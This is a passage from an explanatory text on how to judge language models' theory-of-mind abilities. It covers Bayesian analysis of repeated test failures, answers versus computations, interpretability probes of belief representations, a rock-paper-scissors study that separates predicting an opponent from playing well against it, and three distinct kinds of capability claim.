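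The figure of 243 to 1 depends on the five failures being independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all five prompts share a flaw that makes every model fail, such as a misleading sentence in the story. To keep the overall failure rates at 30 and 90 percent, the rates for prompts without the flaw must be about 22 and 89 percent. Then

P(five failures if able) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22⁵ ≈ 0.10

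P(five failures if unable) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.89⁵ ≈ 0.60.

The five failures now favour inability by only 6 to 1. An able model would rarely fail five sound prompts, so if it fails all five, the prompts almost certainly share a flaw. Running one prompt five times at temperature 0 is even less informative, because five nearly identical failures count as little more than one.

Testing people can help estimate how often an able test-taker fails, though people's failure rate is only a rough guide to a model's. Participants in Strachan and colleagues' study failed half of the altered false-belief stories. If able models also failed half the time, one failure would favour inability by 1.8 to 1, and five independent failures would favour it by 19 to 1.

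### The same answers by a different route

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute over whether models have theory of mind comes from two meanings of "have." It can mean giving the answers people give, or reaching those answers by the same computation. If A is what a character does and M is the mental state people infer from it, people compute M = f(A) and the model computes M′ = f′(A). Researchers can ask whether M′ matches M or whether f′ matches f.

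Hu and colleagues give the example of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching the dot on its own forehead suggests that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be valid for children.

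This removes part of the disagreement. Most of the positive claims rest on models giving the same answers as people on standard tests. Most of the negative claims, based on altered tests, are that models reach their answers differently, which can be true even if the answers match. But the altered tests also measure behaviour, and models have done worse than people on them, so researchers still disagree about how widely the answers match.

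If a model consistently gets a story wrong that people get right, it must be computing its answer differently from them, because the same computation would give the same answer apart from chance errors. A success is less informative, because different computations can produce the same answer.

A model can have a real ability even if it computes its answers differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that it can't *mechanistic chauvinism*. For example, a model can add if it uses a general method, even one that differs from the method children learn, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. For theory of mind, it isn't clear which human computation a model would have to match. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that psychologists still disagree about whether people apply a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or do both.

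Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers. The same survey describes a 2024 experiment on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity during false-belief stories, and the classifiers could identify what the character believed separately from what was true. When the researchers shifted the activity in the directions they had found, the models' answers changed, even on other kinds of theory-of-mind task. These models therefore represent beliefs separately from facts and use the distinction, though perhaps not as people do. A related study found that irrelevant details of the prompt changed models' internal representations of a character's beliefs more than their representations of the facts.

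### Predicting a player and beating one

In *Position*, a paper presented at a 2025 machine learning conference, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they test only whether a model can predict what others will do. The researchers call this *literal* theory of mind, and they call the ability to adapt one's behaviour to others *functional* theory of mind. People who can predict an opponent's next move usually act on the prediction, but the researchers show that a model may not.

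In the main experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured how often the model predicted the opponent's move correctly and how many fewer points it scored per round than perfect play would have. A player choosing at random would score, on average, 1 point per round less than perfect play.

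| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) | 92% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 97% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B (2025) | 64% | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves accurately but still played little better than chance. The reasoning model in the last row played almost perfectly even though it predicted poorly. However, it lost 0.91 points per round against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own, while doing very well against a similar opponent in a coordination game.

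These results show that a model can predict an opponent's moves without responding well to them, so a prediction test alone can't support a claim that a model will respond well to people. They show less clearly that the missing ability is theory of mind. The simple program predicted the opponent's moves by counting earlier ones, which requires no idea of a mind. Llama 3 70B (2024) also lost 0.24 points per round when the prompt gave it the opponent's actual next move. It had nothing left to predict, so its errors must have come from choosing a reply. Riemer and colleagues suspect the cause is difficulty reasoning over the long record of the game.

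### Three different claims

Saying that a model can do a task may mean that it succeeds under some prompt, that it succeeds reliably, or that it does the task the way people do. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can do it under some prompt | A success that luck, a shortcut or a hint is unlikely to explain | Failures on many different prompts, including ones that remove known obstacles |
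| Does it reliably | High scores across many items and ordinary prompts, including altered items | Frequent errors on clear items |
| Does it as people do | Similar errors under equal conditions, and similar steps inside the model | Answers that consistently differ from people's |

Gwern's maxim is about whether a model can succeed with at least one prompt, while Ullman's multiplication example is about whether its method is general enough to be reliable. GPT-4 (June 2023) met the first standard but not the second on the SCALPEL stories about transparent containers.

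Doing a task reliably can conflict with doing it as people do. Most people fail the abstract card task, for example, so a model that reliably solves it is not performing as they do. GPT-5.4 does much better than people on the rearranged-alphabet puzzles, which is a reason to doubt that it solves them in the same way.

A claim that a model *can't* do something is the hardest to support, because it means the model would fail under every reasonable prompt. Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 mostly in single conversations, which was too little evidence for the title *GPT-4 Can't Reason*.
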